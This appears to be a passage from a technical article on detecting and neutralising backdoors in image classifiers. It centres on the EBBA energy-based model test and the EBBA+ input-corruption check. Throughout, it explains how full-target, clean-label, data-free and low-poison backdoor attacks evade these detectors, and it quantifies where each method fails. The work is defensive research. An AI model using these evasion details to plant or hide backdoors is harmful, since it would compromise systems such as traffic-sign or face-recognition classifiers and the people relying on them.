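Real images are not equally far from every training image, and small differences in distance can matter a lot. Yin and colleagues expand the similarity function in *FFCBA* as

$$K(x,x_i) = e^{-2\gamma \lVert x \rVert^2}\, e^{-2\gamma \lVert x_i \rVert^2}\, e^{4\gamma\, x \cdot x_i}$$

The first factor is the same for every training image and cancels. For a black input, every pixel is 0, so the third factor is always 1 and only the second varies, being larger for darker training images. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the squared pixel values add up to 4 for a dark sign and 6 for a bright one, the dark sign gets about 2.7 times as much weight. The kernel model would then favour whichever class has the darkest photographs, with or without a backdoor. The limiting case is a good approximation only if the distances are nearly equal or $\gamma$ is very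 small.

A bigger question is whether kernel regression describes a trained network at all. The justification is neural tangent kernel theory, which shows that a network with infinitely wide layers behaves like a kernel method. Guo and colleagues used the same theory in *AEVA*, an earlier paper that Yin and colleagues cite for their formula. They acknowledge that their result doesn't directly cover a deep neural network, and offer it as an aid to understanding.

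The theory also tends to assume far more poisoning than attackers use. The results in *AEVA* apply as the number of poisoned images grows without limit. The main proof in *SFIBA* sets $N_p = N_b$, so half the training set is poisoned, but its experiments poison 3% or less. With 10 classes and half the data poisoned, the target label has a probability of 0.55 on an unrelated image in the limiting case. With 3% poisoned, that probability would be only 0.127, compared with 0.097 for each other label.

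Trained networks are also much more confident on unfamiliar images than the limiting case implies. In the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on animals and vehicles gave its top label a probability of 0.99 on an image of a house number. Averaging equally weighted labels from a balanced 10-class dataset would give each class a probability of only 0.1.

If training has converged and the biases in the final layer are not penalised, the gradient with respect to each bias is zero. The model's average probability for a label over the whole training set then equals that label's share of the set. With 10 classes and 10% poisoning, the target label's share, and so its average probability, is 0.19. The network can reach this average by giving the target a probability of 1 on triggered images and an average of 0.10 on clean ones. If it learned the backdoor this precisely,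 the target's average probability on clean training images would show no excess.

Training constrains the model less on unrelated images, which may be why EBBA can work. According to Yu and colleagues' gradient, each training step on a triggered image adds some of its features to the target label's weights. Those features come from the whole picture as well as the trigger, so the step tends to raise the target's logit on other images too. Training on clean images then lowers that logit wherever it makes the correct label less probable. No training image shows a sofa or a dog, so the correction may be incomplete on images of them. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, unrelated images could reveal a target label even better than clean task samples would.

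### Choosing the images

The images can come from any task, but some sets work better than others. If a defender used only photographs of red plates, a clean model might rank "no entry" near the top every time because the plates look like that sign. Images that vary in subject, brightness and texture make this kind of coincidence less likely.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), by contrast, tests object detectors with a small set of clean images that match the format of their training data. Object detectors locate and label several objects in a photograph. They first propose many overlapping boxes, each with a class, and then discard the duplicates. The method counts the predicted classes before this last step and flags the model if their distribution is too far from a reference based on the training data. YOLO, a widely used detector,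 learns from whole photographs, so it is tested with whole photographs. Matching the format is meant to ensure that a shift in the predictions comes from the model's general tendency towards certain classes and not from the content of the images.

EBBA's defender has neither images that match the training format nor statistics on the training data, and so can't tell whether a class is suspiciously popular or was just common in the training set. The test has to assume that a clean model favours all labels roughly equally. Yin and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this in *FFCBA*. They argue that a clean model trained on a balanced dataset, when shown the sum of two images from different classes, will give both classes about the same probability. The argument requires the images within a class to be about equally similar to one another, and pixel values not to differ much across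 the dataset. They expect this to hold for some datasets, such as handwritten digits and German traffic signs, but not necessarily for all.

The number of images matters because a label's energy varies from image to image. In the limiting case, suppose the probability of each label has a standard deviation of 0.2 across unrelated images, so that its average over $n$ images has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{n}$. The defender would need 36 images at 10% poisoning, and 3,600 at 1%, to reduce this error to a third of the target's lead. Using more images would not remove a permanent offset in favour of one label, since averaging makes the offset clearer too.

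An experiment in *AEVA* shows how much a detector can gain from combining images. For each label, Guo and colleagues look for a small change that pushes an image into that class. In a backdoored model, the changes that lead to the target label are often concentrated in a few pixels, which produces a high peak. They trained a backdoored model on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 pixel trigger that worked 99.87% of the time. About 47% of the target label's peaks were no higher than those of harmless labels, so a single image would often have missed the backdoor. AEVA therefore takes the highest peak over several images. If the images were independent, the chance of missing the target on all of ten would be 0.05%. The full method was at least 86.7% accurate at identifying backdoored models across several tasks. It uses only the model's predicted label for each input, but unlike EBBA, it needs 40 images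 from each class of the model's own task.

### Evidence that the test works

Gao and colleagues report that, on several benchmark datasets, EBBA detected backdoored models better than the methods they compared it with, and with low overhead. The overhead is low because computing mean label energies requires no training and takes one pass through the model per image, however many classes there are, whereas Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every class.

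Other research supports the general idea that a backdoor can be visible without its trigger. *Model X-ray* (2024) detects backdoors by examining a model's decision boundaries, the borders between regions of input space that receive different labels. These borders look different in clean and backdoored models when plotted in two dimensions. The detector needs only the model's predicted labels for clean inputs, and it can also identify the label that triggered inputs receive if they all receive the same one. The object-detection method depends on a similar effect, a shift in the classes that a backdoored model predicts on clean photographs. Neither result shows that the effect carries over to images from an unrelated task, so the evidence for that part of EBBA comes mainly from Gao and colleagues.

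Some backdoors probably have no such side effect. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) discusses conditional backdoors, which stay inactive, with logits that can be close to normal, until someone performs a particular operation on the model. A platform that ran EBBA on the uploaded version of such a model might miss a backdoor that became active later. Repeating the test on the exact version that goes into use would be an easy precaution.

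Yin and colleagues later tested EBBA against their own attacks, SFIBA and FFCBA. EBBA failed both times because these attacks make every class a target, so no label had an abnormal energy. Gao co-authored both papers, so the evaluations are not independent, but the failures are still informative.

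## What the model test assumes about target labels

EBBA flags a model when one label has much lower energy than the rest. This works only if the attacker chose only a few target labels and poisoned enough training data to make a measurable difference. The backdoor must also bias the model towards those labels even when no trigger is present, and a clean model must not be biased towards any label. The attacker controls the number of targets and the amount of poisoned data, so a defender can't assume that the first two conditions hold.

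The kernel model's limiting case gives a rough prediction for each assumption. When an input is equally unlike every training image, each label's probability equals its share of the training set.

### Few target labels

Suppose an attacker spreads a poisoned share $p$ evenly over $k$ target labels in a model with $M$ classes. In the limiting case, each target label has probability

$$\phi_t = \frac{1-p}{M} + \frac{p}{k}$$

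and every other label has $(1-p)/M$. With 10 classes and 10% poisoning, the target labels become less visible as their number grows:

| Target labels | Each target label | Each other label | Energy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.090 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.100 | none | none |

When every class is a target, each label has probability $1/M$, the same as in a clean model, however much data the attacker poisons. A rule based on the median fails once more than half the labels are targets, because the median is then itself a target's energy and the targets look normal. If nine of ten labels are targets, the outlier is the harmless label, but its energy is unusually high, which the rule does not flag.

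Yin and colleagues' two full-target attacks from 2025 fit this prediction. In the SFIBA tests, they poisoned 3% of CIFAR-10 and of GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset, and 2.5% of the 100-class dataset ImageNet100. The triggers worked more than 99% of the time, but EBBA found no outlying label on any of the three datasets. If all the poisoned ImageNet100 images had shared one target label, the predicted energy gap in the limiting case would be 1.27. The even spread of poisoned images across target labels is therefore a plausible reason EBBA failed.

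The FFCBA result is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues report "quite uniform" label energies and conclude that EBBA is "destined to fail" because every label is a target. But FFCBA also keeps every label correct and poisons only 0.4% of the data, and either of these could have hidden the backdoor even with a single target.

Three of EBBA's authors worked on SFIBA and four on FFCBA. They presumably knew how to run EBBA properly, but they had a reason to present their new attacks as hard to detect. Neural Cleanse, which also compares labels but doesn't use energy, failed too, with an anomaly index below 2 for both attacks.

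Full-target attacks don't need much poison either. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider et al., 2024) controlled models with up to 6,000 classes by poisoning 0.15% of the training data. If all that poison had one target label in a 6,000-class model, the limiting case would make that label about 10 times as probable as any other, which would be more than enough for EBBA to detect. If the poison were spread evenly across the labels, each would still have a probability of 1/6,000.

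Published work does not seem to include measurements of EBBA on attacks with two or three targets. In the 10-class example, two targets leave a gap of 0.44, barely more than the 0.40 difference between the harmless labels in the invented five-sign table. More classes would widen the gap. With 100 classes and 10% poisoning, even five targets leave a gap of 1.17.

### A preference for the target without a trigger

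Research on ordinary classifiers gives some independent support for using the limiting case to explain Gao and colleagues' observation. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and found that the classifiers' predictions moved closer to the training set's label proportions as inputs became less like the training data.

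Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that unfamiliar inputs produced smaller features in the later layers, so the network's constant terms, such as its biases, had more influence on the output. When they set the features to zero, leaving only those constants, the output was close to the label proportions.

In a poisoned training set, those proportions include the poisoned labels, so a network that reverted to them would favour the target label. However, Kang and colleagues didn't test backdoored models, and the effect didn't appear for some inputs, including adversarial ones. They acknowledge that they can't yet say exactly when it occurs or how strong it will be. *LT-Defense* describes a similar effect in backdoored models, where the poisoned data shift the decision boundary towards the target label.

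A clean-label attack leaves the label proportions unchanged, so the limiting case predicts no rise. The target might still be detectable through the features that training on poisoned images adds to its weights.

The closest measurements are for a different detector, MM-BD. For each label, MM-BD searches for an artificial input that maximises the margin between that label's logit and the highest other logit. It flags the model if one label's margin is an outlier. Like EBBA, it compares labels using their logits, but it uses no images.

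*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 models backdoored by four clean-label attacks. MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the target in 100% of trials for SIG and 76% for Refool, but only 30% for the label-consistent attack and 16% for Narcissus. A detector that searches for revealing inputs can therefore sometimes find the target even when its class share is unchanged. EBBA uses ordinary pictures instead and may do worse.

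Restricting the source classes makes no difference in the limiting case, which counts the poisoned labels and ignores which classes the images came from. In practice, it made MM-BD much less reliable. This table gives the share of trials on CIFAR-10 in which it detected the backdoor and identified the target:

| Trigger | Any source class | One source class | One source class, plus correctly labelled triggered images |
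|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 82% | 66% | 40% |
| Chessboard pattern | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Single pixel | 100% | 68% | 20% |
| Blended patch | 98% | 52% | 12% |

The correctly labelled images in the last column serve the same purpose as in the source-specific attacks that Reese and colleagues describe. The patch attacks all mislabelled 0.1% of the training set, so the first row is a fair comparison. The poisoning rates for the other triggers varied, but this doesn't explain the single-pixel result. Detection of that attack fell when it had only one source class, even though it then mislabelled six times as much data.

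Some of the remaining signal may come from backdoors that are less selective than the attacker intended. The patch trigger with one source class also worked on 54% of triggered images from classes it wasn't supposed to affect. Adding the correctly labelled images reduced this to 25%. There seem to be no comparable figures for EBBA.

### No favoured label in a clean model

Yang and colleagues also ran MM-BD five times on each of 10 clean models per dataset. It raised a false alarm in 14% of trials on CIFAR-10, 24% on GTSRB and 22% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, so unequal class sizes can't explain the false alarms there. Yang and colleagues attribute them to classes with unusually strong or distinctive features, which can produce an extreme margin without a backdoor.

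EBBA doesn't search for ideal inputs, so its false positive rate could be higher or lower than that of methods that do. A clean traffic-sign model might cause a false positive if it recognises one sign mainly by a bright round shape, because round shapes appear in many unrelated pictures. A persistent logit offset of the kind that *TriScore* tries to correct would cause the same problem.

Unequal class sizes are a more direct threat. In the earlier ten-class example, a clean class with 19% of the training images looked exactly like the target of an attack with 10% poisoning, so EBBA would report a backdoor that doesn't exist. Much less imbalance is enough to imitate a smaller attack. A class looks like the target of 1% poisoning if it is twice the size of the others in a 100-class dataset, or only 10% larger than the others in a ten-class dataset.

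Research on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images, suggests that trained networks have this problem. *MARVEL* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on such data tend to be overconfident about their largest classes. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng and Ge, 2025) describes networks confusing unfamiliar inputs with the smallest classes as well as the largest, so a false alarm might not always point to the biggest class. Both papers concern the recognition of unfamiliar inputs, and there seem to be no published false positive rates for EBBA on imbalanced data. But *LT-Defense* describes the backdoor's influence as a "long-tailed effect", which suggests that EBBA's signal may be hard to tell apart from ordinary imbalance.

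Imbalance can also hide a backdoor. Suppose the target class has 2% of the clean images and the nine other classes have about 10.9% each. If poisoned images with the target label make up 8% of the final training set, the target's share rises to 9.8% and each of the others falls to 10.0%, so in the limiting case the model looks almost balanced.

### Enough poisoned data

Yang and colleagues chose about the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.1% of the training set was enough for an attack success rate of 99.92%. At that rate, the limiting case predicts an energy gap of 0.01. If probabilities varied between images as much as in the earlier sampling example, a defender would need 360,000 images to reduce the error to a third of the target's lead.

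MM-BD nevertheless detected 82% of these backdoors, so very little poison can leave a strong signal for a detector that searches for it. Other results depended heavily on the poisoning rate. For an attack called Bpp, MM-BD detected 0% of backdoors with 1% poisoning and 66% with 10%. UNICORN, a detector that reconstructs triggers, detected 95% of patch backdoors in its original evaluation with 5% poisoning, but 54% when Yang and colleagues tested it with 0.1%.

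An attacker who can edit the finished model needs no poisoned data. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* describes how to insert a backdoor by changing a few of a classifier's parameters. The label proportions in the training set stay the same, so the limiting case again predicts no rise. EBBA could detect such a backdoor only if the edited parameters also favoured the target label on ordinary images, which an attacker has good reason to avoid.

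### Models with two classes

The usual outlier test can't work on a classifier with only two labels, such as "healthy" and "diseased". The median is halfway between the two label energies, so both labels are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Both anomaly indices are therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whether the energies differ by 0.1 or by 10.

The test works only slightly better with three classes. In the earlier example with a stop sign, a dog and a sofa, "speed limit 80" had the lowest mean energy, at −3, and the others had −2 and −0.67. Its anomaly index is also 0.67. For the lowest-energy class to score above 2, its energy has to be about three times as far from the middle energy as the highest energy is.

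*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) identifies the same weakness in detectors that reconstruct a trigger for each class. These detectors need enough harmless classes to establish which scores are normal, so they don't work with two classes and are less accurate with only a few.

Replacing the outlier test with a limit on the energy gap would not always distinguish a poisoned model from one trained on clean but unbalanced data. With two equally large classes and 10% poisoning, the limiting case gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, an energy gap of 0.20. A clean dataset with 55% healthy scans would produce the same gap.

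### Possible remedies and the data they need

One remedy is to compare each label with the same label in clean models trained for the same task. This would cancel offsets and imbalance that the models share and would work with two classes. It might not help against a full-target attack, because in the limiting case every label gets $1/M$ in both the clean and the backdoored model.

Training reference models also takes many labelled samples and heavy computation, as Xiang and colleagues note. A defender with those resources could use one of the clean models instead. Using public models for the same task would avoid this training, but their training sets may have had different class sizes, and the models could contain backdoors too.

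Correcting for class offsets takes less data, but the images must be clean task samples. Subtracting each class's average logit over EBBA's own unrelated images would make every mean label energy zero, removing the backdoor's signal along with the offset. Gursoy and Mansard used up to 5,000 task images for their correction. Yang and colleagues' class subspace orthogonalization, which suppresses each class's normal features, used 10 clean images per class and reduced MM-BD's false-alarm rate to 4%, 14% and 12% on the same three datasets.

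A list of class sizes might be enough to correct for class imbalance alone. The defender could add the log of each class's share of the training set to that class's label energy, which cancels the advantage of large classes. However, the sizes have to describe the data before the attack. Counts from the poisoned set include the poisoned labels, so in the limiting case this correction would remove exactly the excess that EBBA is meant to detect. A defender who doesn't trust a model's supplier also has little reason to trust the supplier's list.

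Xiang and colleagues avoid comparing labels altogether. To test whether "healthy" is a target label, their method takes clean "diseased" scans and finds a very small change that makes the model classify each one as "healthy". It then applies that change to the other diseased scans. In a clean model, the change usually works only on the scan it was made for, but a trigger works on nearly all of them. The score is the average share of other scans that also switch label, which Xiang and colleagues call expected transferability:

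$$\text{ET} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(P_{\text{MT}} - P_{\text{NT}}\right)$$

For two random scans, $P_{\text{MT}}$ is the probability that each one's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{NT}}$ is the probability that neither change works on the other scan. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. A score above one half indicates a backdoor, regardless of the other label's score. Xiang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small trigger gives a score of 1. The evidence that clean models stay below one half is mainly empirical.

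With 20 clean images per class, the method detected the backdoor and every target label in 239 of 250 two-class models. Both classes were targets in 170 of the 250, and the method identified both in 163 of those. Xiang and colleagues matched the search to the type of trigger, but a real defender would have to run one search for patches and another for faint patterns spread over the image. On 145 clean models, the patch search raised 14 false alarms and the other search raised none.

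The method also works with more classes. Xiang and colleagues tested nine models with one, two or three simultaneous attacks, using one to three clean images per class. The highest score in each backdoored model was between 0.65 and 0.99, while the three clean models scored no higher than 0.27. These experiments didn't include a full-target attack on a model with many classes. A trigger that changes from image to image might not transfer well enough to score above one half.

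## Flagging triggered inputs and recovering their labels by corruption

A defender may have to keep using a model that might contain a backdoor. EBBA+ checks each image as it arrives and, if the image seems to carry a trigger, replaces the model's label with a more plausible one. To do this, it compares the model's outputs on the original image with its outputs on a copy that the defender has corrupted with, for example, noise, blur or compression.

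Gao and colleagues argue that corrupting a triggered image makes its original label more likely to appear among the model's top outputs, and that clean images behave very differently. Blurring the stickered stop sign should therefore move "stop" back towards the top. On a clean stop sign, "stop" is already at the top, so blurring can only keep it there or push it down.

Their abstract calls the score behind this test transferred energy, but gives no formula, list of corruptions or threshold. The procedure below illustrates the principle, but the actual rule may differ.

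### Four signs before and after blur

Suppose the model gives image $x$ the label $a$. The defender blurs the image to get $\tilde{x}$ and runs the blurred copy through the model as well. Let $b$ be the label, other than $a$, with the lowest energy on the blurred copy. A simple measure of how much energy has moved from one label to the other is

$$T = [E(x,b) - E(x,a)] - [E(\tilde{x},b) - E(\tilde{x},a)]$$

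The first bracket is the lead $a$ had over $b$ on the original image. The second is the lead that remains after blurring, which is negative if $b$ has overtaken $a$. A large $T$ means the original label depended on something the blur destroyed. If $T$ exceeds a threshold, the defender flags the image and relabels it with the label that has the lowest energy on the blurred copy. An unflagged image keeps its original label.

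The first two signs in this table start with the same logits as in the earlier examples. The other numbers are invented too, and all are label energies:

| Image | Version | "stop" | "speed limit 80" | "give way" | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered stop sign | Original | −5.0 | −9.0 | −1.0 | |
| | Blurred | −4.2 | −3.1 | −1.3 | 5.1 |
| Clean stop sign | Original | −5.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | |
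| | Blurred | −4.2 | −2.2 | −1.3 | 1.0 |
| Clean "speed limit 80" sign | Original | −1.5 | −6.0 | −1.0 | |
| | Blurred | −1.8 | −4.5 | −1.3 | 1.8 |
| Clean, distant give-way sign | Original | −2.1 | −1.0 | −4.4 | |
| | Blurred | −3.2 | −1.4 | −2.3 | 3.2 |

On the stickered stop sign, "speed limit 80" starts 4.0 ahead of "stop" and ends 1.1 behind it, so $T$ is 5.1. With a threshold of 4, the defender flags the image and changes its label to "stop", which now has a probability of 72%. On the clean stop sign, the lead of "stop" over "speed limit 80" shrinks only from 3.0 to 2.0. The defender keeps that label and the label of the genuine "speed limit 80" sign.

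The distant give-way sign is a harder case. It has no sticker, but it is so small in the photograph that blurring hides its shape and "stop" becomes the top label. A defender who flagged every image whose top label changed would wrongly flag this one and relabel it "stop". Here the size of the change separates it from the stickered sign, but a threshold of 3 would be too low to tell them apart.

Blurring also raises free energy, from −9.02 to −4.53 on the stickered stop sign but only from −5.07 to −4.37 on the clean one. Free energy could therefore flag the sticker, but because it is a single number for the whole image, it could not indicate which label should replace "speed limit 80". Comparing label energies both flags the sticker and identifies the replacement label. Like the model test, it also works with probabilities instead of logits.

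### Using the label that EBBA found

EBBA+ extends EBBA, and the model test could reduce the number of images that need the input test. If EBBA has identified "speed limit 80" as the likely target, the defender could check only images that receive this label. With ten equally common signs, that would cut the extra work by about 90%. It would also prevent false alarms on the distant give-way sign and every other clean image that the model assigns to another class. The remaining false alarms would mostly be genuine "speed limit 80" signs.

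A defender who relied on the shortcut would miss every triggered image if EBBA found no target or picked a harmless label. Full-target attacks are the obvious danger, since no label stands out. Yin and colleagues tested SFIBA and FFCBA against STRIP but not against EBBA+. STRIP perturbs a suspect image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the model's outputs become, and it couldn't tell triggered images from clean ones for either attack. In principle, the check in the table above needs no suspected target label and could still work when each class has its own trigger.

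### Why the original label should return

Gao and colleagues support their claim with a theoretical analysis. The kernel model from their group's later papers shows how such an argument can work. The squared distance in that model splits into one part for the area that the sticker covers, $D_{\text{trigger}}$, and another for the rest of the picture, $D_{\text{rest}}$, so the similarity becomes a product:

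$$K(x,x_i) = e^{-2\gamma D_{\text{trigger}}} \times e^{-2\gamma D_{\text{rest}}}$$

For a stickered stop sign, the poisoned training images score highly on the first factor because they have the same sticker. Clean photographs of stop signs score poorly on the first factor but highly on the second. The backdoor works because the advantage in the small sticker area outweighs everything else.

Now suppose the corruption affects only the sticker and moves its pixels a fraction $s$ of the way towards those of a plain sign. If $S$ is the squared distance between sticker and plain sign, the corrupted patch is at a squared distance of $s^2S$ from the sticker and $(1-s)^2S$ from the plain sign. The advantage of poisoned images in this area, as a ratio of weights, is then

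$$r = e^{2\gamma S(1-2s)}$$

The advantage disappears when the patch is halfway between the two, and beyond that point it favours clean images.

The effect on the labels also depends on how well the rest of the picture identifies the sign. Take a balanced ten-class training set with 10% poisoning, in which the poisoned images come equally from all ten classes. Let the uncorrupted sticker give poisoned images 1,000 times the weight of clean ones, and let the rest of the picture give images of stop signs 20 times the weight of images of other signs. The probabilities for the stickered stop sign are then:

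| How far the sticker has moved | "speed limit 80" | "stop" | Each other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 30% of the way | 65% | 25% | 1.2% |
| Halfway | 13% | 62% | 3.1% |
| All the way | 3.5% | 69% | 3.4% |

"Stop" becomes the top-ranked label when the sticker has moved about 37% of the way. Before any corruption it already ranks second, far behind the target but well ahead of the other eight labels. In this example, "stop" therefore rises only one place, while the energy gap between it and the target changes by 8.1 from the first row to the last. A score based on energy would capture much more of this change than one based on rank.

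The second row matters for output correction. Gao and colleagues claim only that the original label becomes more likely to be among the top outputs, not that it ranks first. At 30%, the model still outputs "speed limit 80". A defender could get "stop" by excluding the label the model gave before corruption and taking the highest-ranked label that remains. However, if the flagged image were clean and the excluded label correct, this rule would guarantee a wrong answer.

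### Too much corruption

A defender doesn't know where the sticker is, so the corruption usually has to cover the whole image, which also damages the features that identify the sign. Suppose corruption moves the sticker halfway to a plain sign, and the rest of the picture now favours stop signs by a factor of 5 instead of 20. The probability of "stop" falls from 62% to 32%, and that of "speed limit 80" rises from 13% to 16%. "Stop" keeps its lead as long as the factor is above 2.25.

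Below that, the model predicts the target label again. Once corruption has removed all useful detail, the factor is 1 and every training image has the same weight. The image is then equivalent to the unrelated input from the model test, and "speed limit 80" has a probability of 19%, against 9% for each other label. The bias that lets EBBA find the target label therefore limits how much corruption EBBA+ can use. The limit is looser when the attacker has poisoned less data. At 1% poisoning, "stop" remains the most probable label until the factor falls to about 1.1.

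Heavy enough corruption would also move this model's prediction for a clean give-way sign towards "speed limit 80". The prediction for a triggered image moves away from the target label under moderate corruption, while the prediction for a clean image of another class moves towards it under heavy corruption. A defender who knew the target label could use the direction of movement as a further clue.

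Under the kernel model, the kind of corruption should also matter. Blur mixes the sticker with the sign around it, which moves the patch towards a plain sign. Random noise, on average, adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training image. This multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels, so noise would weaken the backdoor only by chance. Trained networks may respond to noise differently, so the kernel model alone is not a sufficient basis for choosing corruptions.

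Yin and colleagues prove a related result in *SFIBA* for an invisible trigger confined to a small rectangle. If the trigger moves to a place that doesn't overlap its original position, the target label's probability falls below 0.5, and they conclude that the model no longer outputs the target. Moving the trigger is a very selective form of corruption, since it leaves most of the image unchanged. They also cite earlier experiments in which even small shifts of a fixed trigger sharply reduced the attack success rate.

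The conclusion doesn't quite follow when there are more than two classes, because a label with a probability of 0.4 still wins if no other label exceeds 0.4. The proof also doesn't establish which label replaces the target, and output correction requires the original label to win, not just the trigger to fail.

### Evidence from other ways of disturbing an image

A separate group from the one behind EBBA found independent support for this stronger claim. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues applied adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a model change its answer, to triggered images. The backdoored model then tended to give the images their true labels. This fits the kernel example, where the true label ranks second from the start and takes over once something pushes the target down.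 A blur isn't aimed at the target label, though, so it may be less reliable.

*Mellivora Capensis* (2024), a framework for training a clean model on a poisoned dataset, uses the observation that poisoned samples resist perturbation better than clean ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding, although it looks like the opposite. In the table of signs, the stickered stop sign begins with a lead of 4.0 and the clean one with a lead of 3.0, so a slight disturbance would be more likely to change the label of the clean sign. Poisoned images may need a stronger disturbance to change their label, but still fall back to the true one when the disturbance is strong enough. A defender therefore can't treat every fragile prediction as evidence of a trigger, because with weak corruption the fragile images could mostly be clean.

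*Mask and Restore* (2023) recovers the true label of each test image with less information than EBBA+ needs. It uses only the labels that the suspect model outputs, without extra data or prior knowledge of whether the model has a backdoor, so it can work with hosted services that return only a top label. It addresses triggers that occupy a limited area of the image. EBBA+ needs scores to compute its energies, but it doesn't assume that the trigger is local.

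### Corrupting every image or only checking it

EBBA+ can keep the original label for images it doesn't flag, which limits the loss of accuracy on clean images. Suppose a model is 97% accurate on sharp clean images and 85% accurate on blurred ones. If EBBA+ flagged 5% of the clean images and mislabelled all of them, clean accuracy would still be at least 92%. A simpler defence would blur every image and always use the label of the blurred copy. It would need no threshold, but clean accuracy would fall to 85%.

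*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) notes that defences that transform inputs often fail to balance accuracy against protection. *Lite-BD* criticises papers for often not properly justifying the transformations they choose, and notes that a chosen transformation may fail to disrupt a particular trigger. Gao and colleagues' analysis offers a reason why corruption should work in general, but the calculations above suggest that defenders still need to choose its type and strength carefully.

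### What output correction achieves

Gao and colleagues report that their methods outperformed the baselines at both detection and removal. They note that most earlier methods specialised in one or the other. Their abstract includes no detection rates, attack success rates or times per image.

Those measurements can diverge, as an invented example shows. Suppose a defender tests 1,000 stickered signs, none of them genuine "speed limit 80" signs, and 1,000 clean ones. The check flags 900 of the stickered signs and 50 of the clean ones. One version of the defence rejects flagged images and gives no answer, and the other corrects their labels:

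| Outcome | No defence | Rejecting | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickered: true label | 55 | 55 | 865 |
| Stickered: "speed limit 80" | 940 | 40 | 70 |
| Stickered: another wrong label | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Stickered: no answer | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Clean: true label | 970 | 922 | 942 |
| Clean: wrong label | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Clean: no answer | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The input detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% in both versions. Correction reduces the attack success rate from 94% to 7% and gives 86.5% of stickered signs their true label. Rejection lowers attack success further, to 4%, because correction still labels some flagged images "speed limit 80" after blurring them. But rejection leaves most stickered signs without a label. Correction mislabels more clean images than rejection does, because it labels every flagged image from a degraded copy.

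Triggered inputs are probably far rarer in use than in a test. If one sign in 10,000 has a sticker, then among a million signs, this correction would fix the labels of about 81 of the 100 stickered ones and spoil the labels of about 28,000 clean ones. There would then be fewer errors in total with no defence. But an error chosen by an attacker is worse than a random mistake, because the attacker will pick a moment when it does the most harm. Checking only images with the suspected target label would reduce the number of spoiled labels to roughly 2,800, if the false alarms were spread evenly over ten equally common classes.

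Whether to correct or reject a flagged input depends on what happens when the model gives no answer. A self-driving car cannot wait for someone to inspect a sign, so a probable label may be better than none. A face-recognition lock can stay shut and require a badge instead. Correction could be dangerous there, because it works only when the right answer is one of the model's classes. If an intruder who isn't in any of those classes wears a trigger that makes the model identify them as an employee, the corrected label would just name the employee they most resemble.

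### The backdoor stays in the weights

EBBA+ removes the trigger's effect on the final label. The trigger still changes the logits exactly as before, but software around the model then changes the image to weaken the trigger's effect on the logits. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* instead changes the model's weights to enlarge the logit margin a trigger has to overcome.

The model is therefore protected only while every input passes through the check. That protection ends if an engineer bypasses the check to save time, or if another team adapts the weights to a new set of signs and leaves the check out. A defender could package the model and the check together, but anyone with access to the weights could still separate them.

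The check also has to run for as long as the model is in use. One corrupted copy doubles the number of passes through the model, and three copies quadruple it. If a camera supplies 30 images per second and each pass takes 12 milliseconds, one copy brings the total to 24 milliseconds, within the 33 available. Three copies would bring it to 48, which is too slow unless the hardware can run the passes in parallel. Retraining takes a large amount of computation once, while output correction adds a small amount for every image. A service that charges by the query would also charge for the corrupted copies. However, users can start correcting outputs immediately, even if they can't change the model.

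*Backdoor Defense via Test Time Detecting and Repairing* (2024) uses triggered inputs detected during use to repair the network's weights. Conventional repairs usually start from clean data, for example 5% of the training set. A defender with EBBA+ could save flagged images for a similar repair and rely on output correction until the repair was ready, though false alarms would mix clean images into the collection.

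Another weakness of EBBA+ is that it takes its evidence and its corrected labels from the model that the attacker may have trained. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) argues that this dependence is a fundamental vulnerability of current data-free test-time defences. Its alternative, PRISM, checks the suspect model against an independent vision-language model, which relates images to written descriptions. PRISM combines descriptions of the classes with visual examples learned from the incoming images, and adjusts its decisions as those images arrive instead of using a fixed threshold. The researchers tested it on 17 datasets against 11 attacks.

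An adjustable threshold would also help EBBA+, because someone without clean task samples has no obvious way to choose the cut-off for $T$. They could set it to flag, say, 1% of incoming images, provided that nearly all incoming images are clean. An attacker who could send many triggered images would push the threshold up and get more of them through. An external model relies less on incoming images being clean, but it has to know the task well enough to judge the answers, which is more likely for road signs than for an unusual kind of medical scan.

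## What the input test assumes about corruption

EBBA+ needs a corruption that breaks the trigger but leaves enough of the picture for the model to recognise. Imagine a defender who blurs a stickered stop sign more and more. At some strength, $s_{\text{trigger}}$, the model stops outputting "speed limit 80". At another, $s_{\text{picture}}$, it would no longer recognise the same sign even without the sticker. The true label can win only at strengths between the two, so the assumption is

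$$s_{\text{trigger}} < s_{\text{picture}}$$

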